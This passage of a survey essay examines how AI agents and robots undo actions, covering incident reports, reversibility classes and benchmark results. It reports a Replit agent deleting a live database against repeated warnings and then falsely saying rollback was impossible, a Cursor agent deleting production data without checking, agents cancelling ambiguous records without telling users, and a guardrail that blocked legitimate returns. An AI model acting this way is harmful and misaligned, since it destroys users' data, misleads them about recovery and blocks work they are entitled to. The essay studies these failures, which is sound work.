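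In the DeepSWE runs, no agent spontaneously discarded the earlier agent's changes and started afresh, although the changes were uncommitted and a command or two would have removed them. If Gemini had always started afresh, it would have been back in the situation where it succeeded 72% of the time instead of 20%. But discarding a colleague's work without asking would be rash in many workplaces, and the inherited code looked nearly right. In the median case, it already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

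Most of the agents seem not to have noticed that anything needed undoing. In 59% to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the model, the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. Gemini inherited one project with 11 failing tests, all of which it had passed from a fresh start. It looked through the changes, ran the project's own tests, which passed, and submitted the work without editing any files. Li and colleagues call this "acceptance bias". GPT-6 Sol accepted inherited work less readily. In 11 of 30 failed runs that the researchers examined, it identified the defect and tried to repair it, but failed.

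## Judging beforehand whether an action can be undone

Before deleting something, an agent has to predict whether anyone could recover it. It can't inspect the damage first, as an agent that inherits failed work can. If the deletion was a mistake, the agent has to judge again whether recovery is possible, and its answer may determine whether the user tries to recover anything.

### Two deleted databases

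In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding platform Replit deleted an app's live database after nine days of work on the app. The agent was building it with Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles, and the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything.

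The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back because it had destroyed every version. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes a post by Lemkin saying "the rollback did work". Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Both would be right if Lemkin started a rollback that Replit's software carried out.

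SaaStr says the agent made the false claim partly because it lacked access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the error came at least partly from the harness. SaaStr also says the claim nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim instead of relying on it.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate set-up for testing, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, but that volume held the production database (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

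When PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, confronted the agent, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. This describes a mistake about what would be deleted rather than about whether the deletion could be undone. A model's later explanation is also weak evidence of why it acted.

The accounts differ on whether the backups were deleted. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, wrote that the agent had deleted the database and all the backups attached to the volume. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's version, in which the deletion only made those backups look unavailable. Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Both sides agree that Railway restored the data within about half an hour of Crane reaching its chief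 executive.

Reading the documentation wouldn't have helped the agent predict this. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Less than two weeks earlier, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, had asked Railway to recover a volume deleted by mistake through the same interface. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent and quoted the documentation saying so. Perhaps no other copy existed, or the employee didn't know of one. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the programming interface.

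Neither incident shows how often agents misjudge whether an action can be undone. Both became news because they were dramatic, and nobody counted the sessions in which an agent deleted the right thing, or deleted the wrong thing and restored it. Abdelwahab writes that agents tend to keep going after a mistake, sometimes making matters worse, but gives no figures. In both cases people recovered the data, and the accounts don't describe either agent trying to, so the incidents can't show whether the agents would have been worse at restoring a database than at creating one.

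### Five classes of reversibility

A more systematic approach is to label each tool in advance by how far its effects can be undone. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five such labels, each with a suggested rule for when an agent may act without asking.

| Class | Name | What undoing the action involves | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
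| R1 | Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that nobody outside has seen change | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action that reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort without a known limit | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without authorisation |

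An action can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. The user or agent responsible for the action must already be able to restore that state without outside help. And nobody outside must have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The Replit agent was wrong to think the first condition failed, since a usable earlier version existed. In the PocketOS case a copy also existed, but the second condition failed because only Railway could restore it.

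Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. They labelled 333 as having no effect. They labelled 115 of the other 203 irreversible and only 31 restorable.

Many of these tools already have simpler labels from their developers, which indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy something and whether it reaches outside systems. The researchers translated these labels into their own classes and compared the results for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 (24.5%), with the developers' labels implying a more cautious class in 85 cases and a less cautious one in 33. The 118 include all 13 compensable tools in the comparison, which were bound to differ because the simpler labels cannot express compensation.

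A reviewer then rated 148 tools and matched the registry on 75 (50.7%). Of the other 73, the reviewer put 67 in a higher class than the registry did and six in a lower one. The reviewer disagreed most with the registry about restorable tools, agreeing on only one of the 31 that the registry put in this class.

Waghmare and Sufi warn against reading either figure as an error rate. They drafted the registry with AI assistance and still treat its labels as provisional. Sufi reviewed the labels and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148 tools, so the review was not independent. Some differences came from the definitions. For example, if an automatic notification counts as letting an outsider see the change, very few actions in a shared workspace are exactly restorable.

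The classes also did not reduce interruptions. In recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a guard based on the classes would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that requires approval before every change. Some of the guard's requests occur because it also treats sending information out as irreversible once the agent has read data.

### Going back to the start and putting things right

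Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery procedures on real files and databases. In the file experiment, their software saved a copy of a text file before making an edit that represented an agent's mistake. In some cases, it was followed by a second edit that represented a colleague's later work. The software then tried to undo the first edit in three ways. The first method restored the saved copy. The second restored it only if the file hadn't changed since the mistake. The third, a three-way merge, compared the original, the mistaken version and the current file, and tried to remove only the mistake.

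| Later work on the file | Put the saved copy back | Put it back only if nothing has changed | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Edit to another paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the mistake and keeps the later work |
| Edit to the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

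Each procedure gave the same result on all four versions of the file. The experiment shows what the procedures do but doesn't measure agents' skill, because no agent had to choose a procedure.

In the second row, putting the saved copy back restores the file's starting state exactly but deletes a colleague's paragraph. The merge corrects the mistake but doesn't return the file to its starting state, so a checker that compares the file only with the original would pass the restored copy and fail the merged one. In the third row, leaving the file alone repairs nothing, but it preserves the colleague's work until a person can decide what to keep.

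The same problem arose in a database. The software created a table by mistake, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database match its starting state exactly, but it also erased the new row. In Git, a colleague added a commit after a mistaken one. A command that removes the latest commit then took the colleague's commit out of the branch's history and left the mistake in place, though the colleague's file survived on disk.

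Other cases show why a tool's name is a poor guide to its class. The registry listed committing changes in Git as restorable, and the documented way to undo a commit usually worked. When the commit completed a merge, however, the same procedure restored the files but not Git's record that a merge had been in progress.

The effect of closing a browser tab with unsaved text was even harder to predict. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from a formatted editor. An agent that knows only that its next action is "close tab" therefore can't tell whether the text could be recovered. It would have to find out which browser and editor the user has, or save the text first.

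### Asking a critic or searching for a way back

Judging each action just before the agent takes it is one way to avoid relying on fixed labels. Kang and colleagues compared two methods of doing this in their study of POLAR, the guardrail that grades actions by reversibility. In one, a second language model acts as a critic and can block the action. In the other, POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would reverse the proposed one.

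The search works backwards through the actions that the agent proposes. For each one, it consults a handwritten list of possible reversals and checks whether their conditions hold in the current database. Every reversing step *u* receives a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1. For a step that compensates, the score is

φ(*u*) = *w*(1 − *l*)

where *w* is the list author's confidence in the entry and *l* is the loss that remains, such as a cancellation fee. Actions with irreversible outside effects, such as sending an email, score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the agent's proposal if that is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

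The critic, GPT-4o mini, received the conversation history and made two judgements about each proposed change. Kang and colleagues adapted this method from InferAct, a system that reasons about intent. They also wrote a prompt that simply asks a model whether an action is reversible, with "reversible" and "irreversible" as the only permitted answers, but didn't use it in the main comparison.

The table shows average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for simulated airline customer service.

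| Agent's model | No guardrail | Critic | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | 0.333 | 0.387 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.402 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | 0.393 | 0.462 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.478 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 | 0.423 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | 0.527 | 0.541 |

POLAR scored higher than the critic with every model here, although the differences for the last two are within the margin of error. On both retail and telecom tasks, the critic did better with five of the six models. Both methods lowered the airline scores of the two strongest agents, so a guardrail can do a competent agent more harm than good.

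These scores measure task completion, so they don't show how accurately either method judged reversibility. Kang and colleagues didn't run the reverse sequences to check whether they worked, and didn't label the blocked actions as reversible or irreversible. A direct test would count how often models correctly predicted the results of recovery attempts that researchers had actually run, such as those on Git and browser tabs.

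POLAR's gain may come from blocking changes in general rather than from judging whether they can be reversed. In a separate experiment with Qwen3 8B on airline tasks, the researchers allowed only exact inverses as reversals. The airline list contains none, so the guardrail refused nearly every change. The agent's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Weak agents probably propose many wrong changes, so blocking almost all changes would help them whether or not the changes are reversible.

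A rule that every action must be reversible can stop an agent from undoing what the customer wants undone. In retail, POLAR most often blocked returns, exchanges and order cancellations, and on airline tasks it often blocked flight changes and reservation cancellations. Many of these actions undo a purchase or a booking. With GPT-OSS-120B, POLAR blocked 150 attempted returns, and the agent's retail score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The researchers didn't check how many of those returns were legitimate, but blocking legitimate returns is a plausible reason for the drop. An agent behind such a guardrail could show a reversal gap that came entirely from its harness.

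### Acting more freely when an undo tool exists

An agent's willingness to act may also depend on whether it has been told the action is reversible. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested this with requests that might refer to more than one record. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when the search reports two matches but shows only one. If the agent cancels the reservation it can see, it may cancel a different Sophia Silva's flight.

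Zhao and colleagues argue that the agent may act in one of three circumstances: when it has seen that only one reservation fits, when the user has settled the matter, or when it tells the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone. The third option wasn't available in most of their tests, because the action was permanent according to the cancellation tool's description. For 13 agents, they also ran a version in which they supplied a restore tool and wrote in the description that this tool could undo the action at any time. Both versions used the same ambiguous requests, with 80 runs per agent in each.

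Agents that had held back acted more often when the conditions changed. In one condition, the user first asked for an action on a clearly identified record and then made the ambiguous request, and four agents' rates of acting on that second request rose by 21 to 44 percentage points. In another, the search tool's description warned that it returned only the first match, and three agents' rates rose by 29 to 38 points.

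Acting more readily is reasonable if a mistake is easy to reverse, but the user has to know that there may be a mistake. When the search showed a second match, 12 of the 13 agents acted in at least some runs, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the other match in at most half of those runs. The scoring was lenient, since a final message could count as telling the user just by containing a word such as "both" or "another".

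With the version of the tool that made cancellations permanent, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other matching reservation in 63% of the runs in which it acted. It did so only after it had cancelled a reservation, when telling the user was of little use.

These 13 agents don't include the newest models. With the permanent version, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always opened the second record when the search reported one, and never acted without asking. When the search showed one record with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs, so their caution depended on the search revealing the problem. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether an undo tool would make these three models less careful.

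The experiment compares how agents handle the same action when they are and aren't told it can be undone. It doesn't measure a reversal gap, because nobody asked the agents to restore the records, and the researchers scored only whether agents acted, asked or told the user. The researchers also changed both the description and the set of tools, so being told the action could be undone might have been enough to make agents act. That would matter when the description is wrong, for example if it said a Git tool's actions could be undone but the tool lost the record of a merge.

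## Physical actions and their reversals in robots and image models

Robot benchmarks often include both an action and its opposite, such as opening and closing a drawer, with the same robot and the same kind of drawer. These tasks are closer to matched pairs than most tests of software agents. But the simulator usually sets up each task from scratch, so a robot told to close a drawer finds it already open and isn't undoing its own work. The two success rates show which direction is harder for the robot, but the tests leave out much of what makes undoing hard for software agents, such as working out what has changed.

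### Taking things apart and putting them together

To put a peg into a tight hole, a robot has to bring it to the hole, correct its position, line it up and push. If the peg is slightly tilted, it jams. To take the peg out, the robot only has to pull hard enough to overcome friction, because the peg is already lined up and the walls of the hole keep it straight. Removal also needs less precision, since the peg can usually end up anywhere on the table instead of in one correct position.

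Researchers have long used this difference to teach robots assembly. In *Form2Fit*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2019) trained a robot to pack objects into kits by first having it unpack them. The robot lifted each object out of a full kit with a suction cup, put it down at a random place on the table and recorded both positions. Once the kit was empty, the robot ran the recording backwards to return each object to its slot. Each removal thus provided an example of how to insert an object, and the kit was full again for the next round. Collecting about 500 rounds for a kit took eight to ten hours.

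Reversing the recordings also put the moves in a useful order. In a kit with two layers of deodorants, the robot has to take out the top layer first, so the reversed recording fills the bottom layer first. After training, the robot placed objects correctly about 90% of the time in familiar kits and over 86% of the time with new objects and kits.

During data collection, the robot could refill a kit without knowing which object fitted which slot, because it had a record of its own moves. It needed its training only when the objects lay somewhere it hadn't put them. The record worked only if nothing else moved, so the researchers fixed the kit to the table in case a failed grasp shifted it.

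Reversing a recording of a robot pulling out a tight peg isn't enough to teach it to insert one. In *Visual-Tactile Peg-in-Hole Assembly Learning from Peg-out-of-Hole Disassembly*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first had a simulated robot learn to pull pegs out by trial and error. The reversed recordings gave realistic positions and camera images for insertion but unrealistic touch signals, because a peg touches almost nothing once it has left the hole, while a peg on its way in bumps against the rim and gets stuck. They therefore replayed the reversed movements in the simulator to generate new touch signals. In half of the recordings, they also moved the peg up to 2 cm off course just before it reached the hole and then back again, to give the robot examples of correcting a miss.

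The robot then practised insertion, with the recordings making up 30% of its training examples at first and none by the end. In simulation, it succeeded in 80.6% of trials, 18.1 percentage points more than a robot that had learned insertion from scratch. Without the added detours, the success rate was 14.8 points lower, so most of this advantage depended on them. A robot that only copied the reversed recordings, without practising, scored 11.4 points below the full method but still did better than the one that learned from scratch.

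On a real robot, the average success rate was 72.1%. In the published results for three shapes of peg, the robot did better when the fit was looser, succeeding in 58% of trials when the gap between peg and hole was 0.5 mm, 73% when it was 1 mm and 87% when it was 2 mm.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the robot learned extraction faster than insertion and earned higher rewards for it. They present this comparison as training curves, so it doesn't yield a reversal gap in percentage points. Undoing is therefore easier when it means extracting a peg that started outside the hole, and harder when the peg started inside.

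### Learning speed in both directions

Jiang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, identified 12 pairs of opposite tasks in Meta-World, a benchmark for simulated robot arms. They gave the robot ten expert demonstrations of each task and then let it practise. The table shows the average number of practice attempts before the robot reached a 100% success rate. Training ended after 500 attempts, so 500 means that the robot never did.

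| Task | Attempts needed | Opposite task | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 284 | Close it | 40 |
| Open a door | 252 | Close it | 100 |
| Lock a door | 360 | Unlock it | 196 |
| Insert a peg | 328 | Pull it out | 164 |
| Slide a plate sideways | 228 | Slide it back | 196 |
| Open a window | 84 | Close it | 80 |
| Open a faucet | 96 | Close it | 124 |
| Slide a plate forwards | 208 | Slide it back | 256 |
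| Fit a nut onto a peg | 460 | Take it off | 500 |
| Push a mug to a coffee machine | 288 | Pull it away | 444 |
| Push an object to a target | 288 | Push it back | 480 |
| Press a handle down | 32 | Pull it up | 244 |

The opposite task was quicker to learn in six pairs and slower in the other six. This count depends on which task comes first in each pair, and for a plate or a handle that choice is arbitrary. The quickest tasks are all ones the robot can do by pushing. It can close a drawer or press a handle down with any part of its hand, but to open the drawer or pull the handle up it first has to get hold of something.

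The robot never fully learned to remove the nut from the peg, which is an exception to the idea that taking things apart is easier than putting them together. Jiang and colleagues don't explain this result, but it may be because the robot has to grip the nut while it sits around the peg, whereas a nut waiting to be fitted lies free.

They were mainly interested in whether practice in one direction could speed up learning in the other. Their method depends on whether the robot's movements can run backwards, which they illustrate with two kinds of door in another simulator, Robosuite. One opens toward the robot, which can push it shut with an open hand but has to grasp the handle and pull to open it. The other opens away from the robot, which has to hold the handle both to open it and to close it.

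Suppose the robot goes from state *s* to state *s*′ while closing a door. A neural network *h* estimates the action that would lead from *s*′ back to *s*. A second network *g* then predicts where this action would really lead:

*ŝ* = *g*(*s*′, *h*(*s*′, *s*))

If the predicted state *ŝ* is close enough to *s*, the software adds the reversed step to the training examples for opening the door. The reversed step is usually possible if the robot held the handle, but it usually fails the check if the robot pushed the door shut with an open hand, because withdrawing the hand doesn't move the door. When the researchers skipped the check, the reversed steps made the robot worse at opening and closing this kind of door.

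Even then, the door's movement can be reversed. The software therefore records the door's angle throughout a successful closing. It then rewards the robot learning to open the door for moving it through the same angles in the opposite order, regardless of how the robot's hand moves.

With both techniques, the robot's typical success rate on ten Robosuite tasks after 100,000 steps of practice rose from 62% to 92%. These tasks included both kinds of door, pegs, nuts and stacked blocks. In Meta-World, the number of attempts the robot needed to learn to open a drawer fell from 284 to 200, and to close one, from 40 to 16. But the robot still failed to master taking off the nut, and it needed 156 attempts instead of 124 to learn to close the faucet.

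### Bringing back a pushed cube

A pushed cube is like the door pushed shut with an open hand, since withdrawing the arm doesn't bring it back. Yildirim and colleagues therefore derive a goal for the reversal from a description of the original action in the STRIPS notation of planning theory, and let the robot find its own way to reach it. If Pre stands for the preconditions of an action *o*, Add for the facts it adds and Del for those it deletes, the goal of its inverse is

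*I*(*o*) = Pre ∪ Del ∪ ¬Add

The robot has to make the preconditions true again, restore every fact that the action deleted and make every fact that it added false.

In the experiment, the push has three preconditions: the cube is at its starting point, the hand is near the cube and the gripper is open. The push deletes the fact that the cube is at its starting point and adds the fact that it is at the target. The inverse goal is therefore that all three preconditions hold and the cube isn't at the target.

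The formula works only if the description of the action is complete. If the push also knocked over a cup that the description doesn't mention, achieving the inverse goal leaves the cup on its side. Every added fact must also have been false before the action. If an agent "turned on" Wi-Fi that was already on, the inverse goal would be to turn it off, which would not restore the earlier state.

Yildirim and colleagues tested the approach on one simulated task with ten random seeds, counting a trial as a success if the cube ended within 1 cm of its starting point. A planner first used a small set of ready-made movements to have the robot pick up the cube and put it down near the start. This met three of the four conditions but left the cube 17 mm off on average, so only one trial in ten succeeded. The researchers then trained the robot by trial and error, rewarding it for moving the cube closer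 to the starting point and penalizing it for breaking any of the three conditions already met. With this extra step, nine trials in ten succeeded, and the average error fell to 1.4 mm.

The design of the reward mattered a great deal. In another version, the robot was rewarded for keeping the three conditions met, rather than only penalized for breaking them. It learned to stay still, and its success rate was 10%, no better than the plan alone.

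The rise from 10% to 90% probably exaggerates how difficult the reversal was. The researchers ran these trials with a disturbance of up to 2 cm where the learned movement took over from the plan, which alone could account for much of the 17 mm error. Adding random movements to the plan, with no learning, brought the success rate to 50%. With only ten trials, nine successes are also compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%. The forward push was a fixed script that the robot didn't have to learn, so the experiment can't show whether pushing the cube is easier for robots than bringing it back. It does show that a correct plan for undoing something can fail because the robot carries it out too imprecisely.

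### Success rates for natural opposites

The table shows how often two robot models succeeded at individual tasks and at their opposites in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen. A positive difference means that the opposite was harder. *SLA* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *WorldToken* (2026) describes another, which learns by imitating recorded demonstrations.

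| Task and its opposite | Model | Task | Opposite | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, close it | SLA | 84.0% | 97.3% | −13.3 |
| Open a drawer, close it | WorldToken | 83.0% | 98.0% | −15.0 |
| Open a single door, close it | WorldToken | 64.0% | 85.7% | −21.7 |
| Open a double door, close it | SLA | 95.3% | 90.0% | +5.3 |
| Turn the stove on, turn it off | SLA | 49.3% | 22.7% | +26.6 |
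| Turn the faucet on, turn it off | SLA | 72.0% | 94.0% | −22.0 |
| Turn the microwave on, turn it off | SLA | 93.3% | 100% | −6.7 |
| Move an object from counter to cabinet, move one back | SLA | 54.7% | 21.3% | +33.4 |
| Move an object from counter to sink, move one back | SLA | 68.0% | 58.0% | +10.0 |
| Move an object from counter to microwave, move one back | SLA | 41.3% | 34.7% | +6.6 |

Each SLA figure comes from 150 trials, and each WorldToken figure averages two training runs with 150 trials each. With so few trials, the differences for the double door, the sink and moving objects in and out of the microwave could be due to chance.

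Both models closed drawers more reliably than they opened them, and WorldToken was also better at closing single doors than at opening them. The reason is probably the same as in Meta-World. The robot can push a drawer or door shut, but has to hook or grasp a handle to open one.

Moving objects shows the opposite pattern. SLA put objects into the cabinet more than twice as often as it got them out. WorldToken also had difficulty getting them out, succeeding in only about 16% of trials. Taking things out isn't inherently hard, since a peg is easier to take out of a hole than to put in. The peg has to fit into a narrow space, whereas the hard part of moving food from a cabinet to a counter is probably reaching between the shelves and gripping it, because the counter has plenty of room to put it down.

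The stove and the faucet are harder to explain. A stove knob has many positions that count as on and only one that counts as off, so turning it off may require more precision. By the same reasoning, a faucet should also be harder to turn off, but SLA did much better at turning it off.

If the first task in each pair is counted as the forward task, SLA averages 69.7% on its eight forward tasks and 64.8% on their opposites, a gap of about 5 points. This average is weak evidence of a real difference, because the gap ranges from −22 to +33 points across pairs and the average has a standard error of nearly 7 points. It would also be reasonable to call removing food from a cabinet the forward task, and relabelling that one pair would make the average gap slightly negative.

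The size of a gap also depends on how much training a robot has had. *WorldToken* reports results for training sets of five sizes. With the smallest, the model opened drawers in 23% of trials and closed them in 88%, a difference of 64 points. With a set 58 times as large, the difference was 15 points. Part of the narrowing was inevitable, because closing had little room to improve. Success rates for single doors had more room to rise, and the difference fell only from 29 to 22 points. A gap measured on a poorly trained robot can therefore greatly overstate how much harder one direction is.

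Comparing opposites that involve different objects is also risky. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) gives results for 18 simple RoboCasa tasks, each with 30 trials. The model succeeded in 76% of trials on the three opening tasks and 34% on the three closing tasks, which seems to contradict the table. But the opening tasks involved a cabinet, a drawer and the head of a stand mixer, while the closing tasks involved a fridge, a toaster oven and the lid of a blender. The model closed the blender lid in only 13% of trials, which accounts for much of the difference, and no task required the robot to open that lid.

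Not every robot is better at closing drawers than opening them. *MVISTA-4D* (2026) describes a system that predicts how a scene will change and derives the robot's movements from the prediction. On another benchmark, RLBench, it opened drawers in 98% of trials and closed them in 91%. Three other methods scored 80% for opening and 88% for closing, 68% and 62%, and 15% and 18%. Two of the four methods were better at opening and two at closing. The physics of a drawer makes some movements easier than others, but the way a robot chooses its movements can cancel out that advantage.

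### Picturing an action and its reversal

Image models can show the expected result of an action without moving anything, so grip and friction can't make one direction harder for them. *Do-Undo* (Mahajan, Kadambi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether these models can picture a household action and then its reversal. The current version of the test, *Do-Undo Bench*, has 451 items from videos of people working in kitchens. In one item, the model is given a photo of a closed drawer, told to open it, and has to generate an image of the result. It is then told to close the drawer, and the new image should match the original photo. The test excludes irreversible actions, such as cutting.

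A separate classifier identifies the action in each image, and the action score is the percentage of images for which it identifies the right one. The classifier is correct for only 78.27% of real photos, so even perfect images wouldn't score 100%. The table shows the action scores of three models without extra training. The last column is the forward score squared, for reasons explained below.

| Model | Forward | Reverse | Forward score squared |
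|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 52.3% | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| BAGEL | 57.9% | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Flux Kontext | 52.2% | 30.1% | 27.3% |

All three models scored 22 to 24 points lower in reverse, but the drop may only reflect errors carried over from the forward step, not a reversal gap. Suppose the model has to start the reversal from the image it has just generated. If the drawer in that image is still closed, the model can't show it closing. A model equally good in both directions would then have to succeed at both steps to pass the reverse test. If those successes were independent, its reverse score would be the square of its forward score. The actual reverse scores equal or slightly exceed that figure.

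This explanation depends on which image the models started from, which Mahajan and colleagues don't specify for the main scores. They specify it only for a separate set of "multiturn" results, in which the model started from its own forward image and could also see the original photo. If the models behind the main scores started from the real photo of the open drawer, carried-over errors can't explain the drop, and reversal itself becomes a more likely cause.

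Another explanation is that some actions are harder to picture than others. This can't account for much of the drop in the 159 items about switching things on or off, because 81 start with turning something on and 78 with turning something off. The rest of the test is less balanced. It has 56 items that start with opening something and only 14 that start with closing something, so a general weakness at closing would lower the reverse scores.

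The reverse examples are also more artificial. People performed the forward actions on camera, but the reversals are the same video frames in the opposite order, with instructions that a language model wrote from the reordered frames. If the frames or instructions look unnatural, the image model or the classifier could make more mistakes on the reversals.

Other measures show a smaller drop or none. The share of images in which the classifier recognised the right object fell by 5 to 8 points. Similarity to the correct photo was almost the same in both directions, at 0.817 and 0.815 for Qwen-Image. But a model that ignores both instructions and returns the original photo each time gets a perfect similarity score for the reversal.

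In the earlier version of the test, which had 662 items, Google's Gemini model also rated the images on a ten-point scale. For following the instruction, Qwen-Image scored 8.4 forward and 8.0 in reverse, and the other models also lost less than half a point. Scores for keeping the object recognisable fell further, from 8.8 to 7.6 for Qwen-Image. This pattern would be expected if the models worked from their own flawed images, because the object would drift further from the original with each step. The evidence is weak, though, because Gemini could have given lower scores in reverse for other reasons.

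Mahajan and colleagues then trained BAGEL on 22,529 pairs of photos from the same kitchen videos. In the forward half of the training, the model received the photo from before an action and had to produce the one from after it. In the reverse half, it received the real "after" photo and had to produce the "before" photo. They also trained a version on the forward direction only.

| Version of BAGEL | Forward | Reverse | Difference in points |
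|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 57.9% | 33.5% | 24.4 |
| Trained on forward actions only | 55.9% | 34.6% | 21.3 |
| Trained on both directions | 58.8% | 36.3% | 22.5 |

Training on both directions produced the highest scores, and people preferred the resulting images to the original model's 66.7% of the time. But it raised the reverse score by less than 3 points, and most of the gap between the forward and reverse scores remained. Adding reverse examples to forward-only training raised the forward score by 2.9 points and the reverse score by 1.7. On this measure, the reverse examples helped the model depict actions in general, but didn't help it more with reversals than with forward actions.

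In the earlier version, the researchers also tried to teach restoration more directly by penalizing every difference between the original photo and the model's reversed image. People approved of the resulting images 33.3% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the model trained on both directions without the penalty and 41.6% for the original BAGEL.

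## Walking away, cancelling and de-escalating

A robot can undo opening a drawer by closing it, but a buyer can't fully undo an offer by withdrawing it, because the supplier still knows roughly what the buyer was willing to pay.

An agent dealing with another party can withdraw an offer, leave a negotiation without a deal, end a contract or step back from a threat. None of these fully restores the earlier state, because the other side still knows what it has learned. A gym keeps a former member's address and payment history, and a government that watches a rival mobilise and then stand down learns how that rival behaves under pressure. Researchers therefore check whether the agent ends up without the bad deal or the subscription, or at a lower level of conflict. Leaving without a deal is closer to stopping than to reversing, since the agent may have changed nothing that it needs to undo.

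### Refusing a bad deal

A negotiator's fallback is the best result it can get without the deal on the table. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, uses the common name, BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). A negotiator should not accept an offer ω whose value *u*(ω) is less than the fallback's value *b*.

This example uses numbers from a game that Liang and Xu (2026) gave to language models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A shop buys a product wholesale and sells it for $60 a unit. Demand averages 40 units but varies, so a shop with 40 in stock can expect to sell about 36 and take in about $2,160. If the manufacturer offers 40 units for $2,300, the shop would lose about $140, so it should refuse even if its fallback is worth nothing. At $1,900, the shop would make about $260, which is better than nothing. But if another supplier has already offered a contract worth $400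 in profit, the shop should walk away from the $1,900 offer unless it can talk the price down by at least another $140.

Liang and Xu tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model played 240 negotiations of up to ten rounds against a copy of itself and was told to reject any deal that would lose it money. In the game, an agent that leaves without a deal always gets zero, and some contract is always profitable for both sides. Leaving is therefore never the best outcome, so the experiment tests only whether agents refuse offers that would lose them money.

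The three flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, never signed a contract that lost money for either side. The three mid-tier models did so in 0.6% of negotiations and the three weakest in 19.2%. Most of these contracts came from two older models in the weakest group, GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%). The third, Gemini 2.5 Flash, signed them in only 2.9% of negotiations.

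In 109 of the 138 loss-making contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from sales. In the other 29, the seller accepted less than its costs. Sellers have an easier calculation because they know their costs, whereas buyers have to estimate sales. This pattern suggests that the models made these deals more because of poor arithmetic than because they were reluctant to refuse, although Liang and Xu note that a model could also have calculated the loss correctly and ignored the instruction.

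The models' opening offers and bargaining were less polished. Buyers who made the first offer asked for close to the ideal quantity, averaging 41.6 units when the ideal was 40 and 77.8 when it was 80. Sellers, who didn't know which kind of buyer they faced, opened at 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two ideals. In theory, rational players would agree after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. Their contracts still achieved most of the highest possible joint profit, 98.9% for the flagship models and 91.0% for the weakest group. Joint profit is a lenient measure because it counts both sides' gains, so a contract that is very bad for the buyer can still score well.

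*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether agents leave when leaving is best. In it, 13 models haggle over a single price with a simulated buyer or seller for up to ten rounds. The agent knows its own limit but not the other side's. In a third of the 1,800 negotiations per model, the buyer's maximum price is below the seller's minimum, so any price the other side would accept is a loss for the agent. The table shows results for six of the models and for a simple program that moves 1% of the remaining distance towards its limit with each offer.

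| Agent | Agrees when a good deal exists | Share of the available gain it wins | Agrees when every deal is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.2% | 60.4% | 0.17% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 0% |
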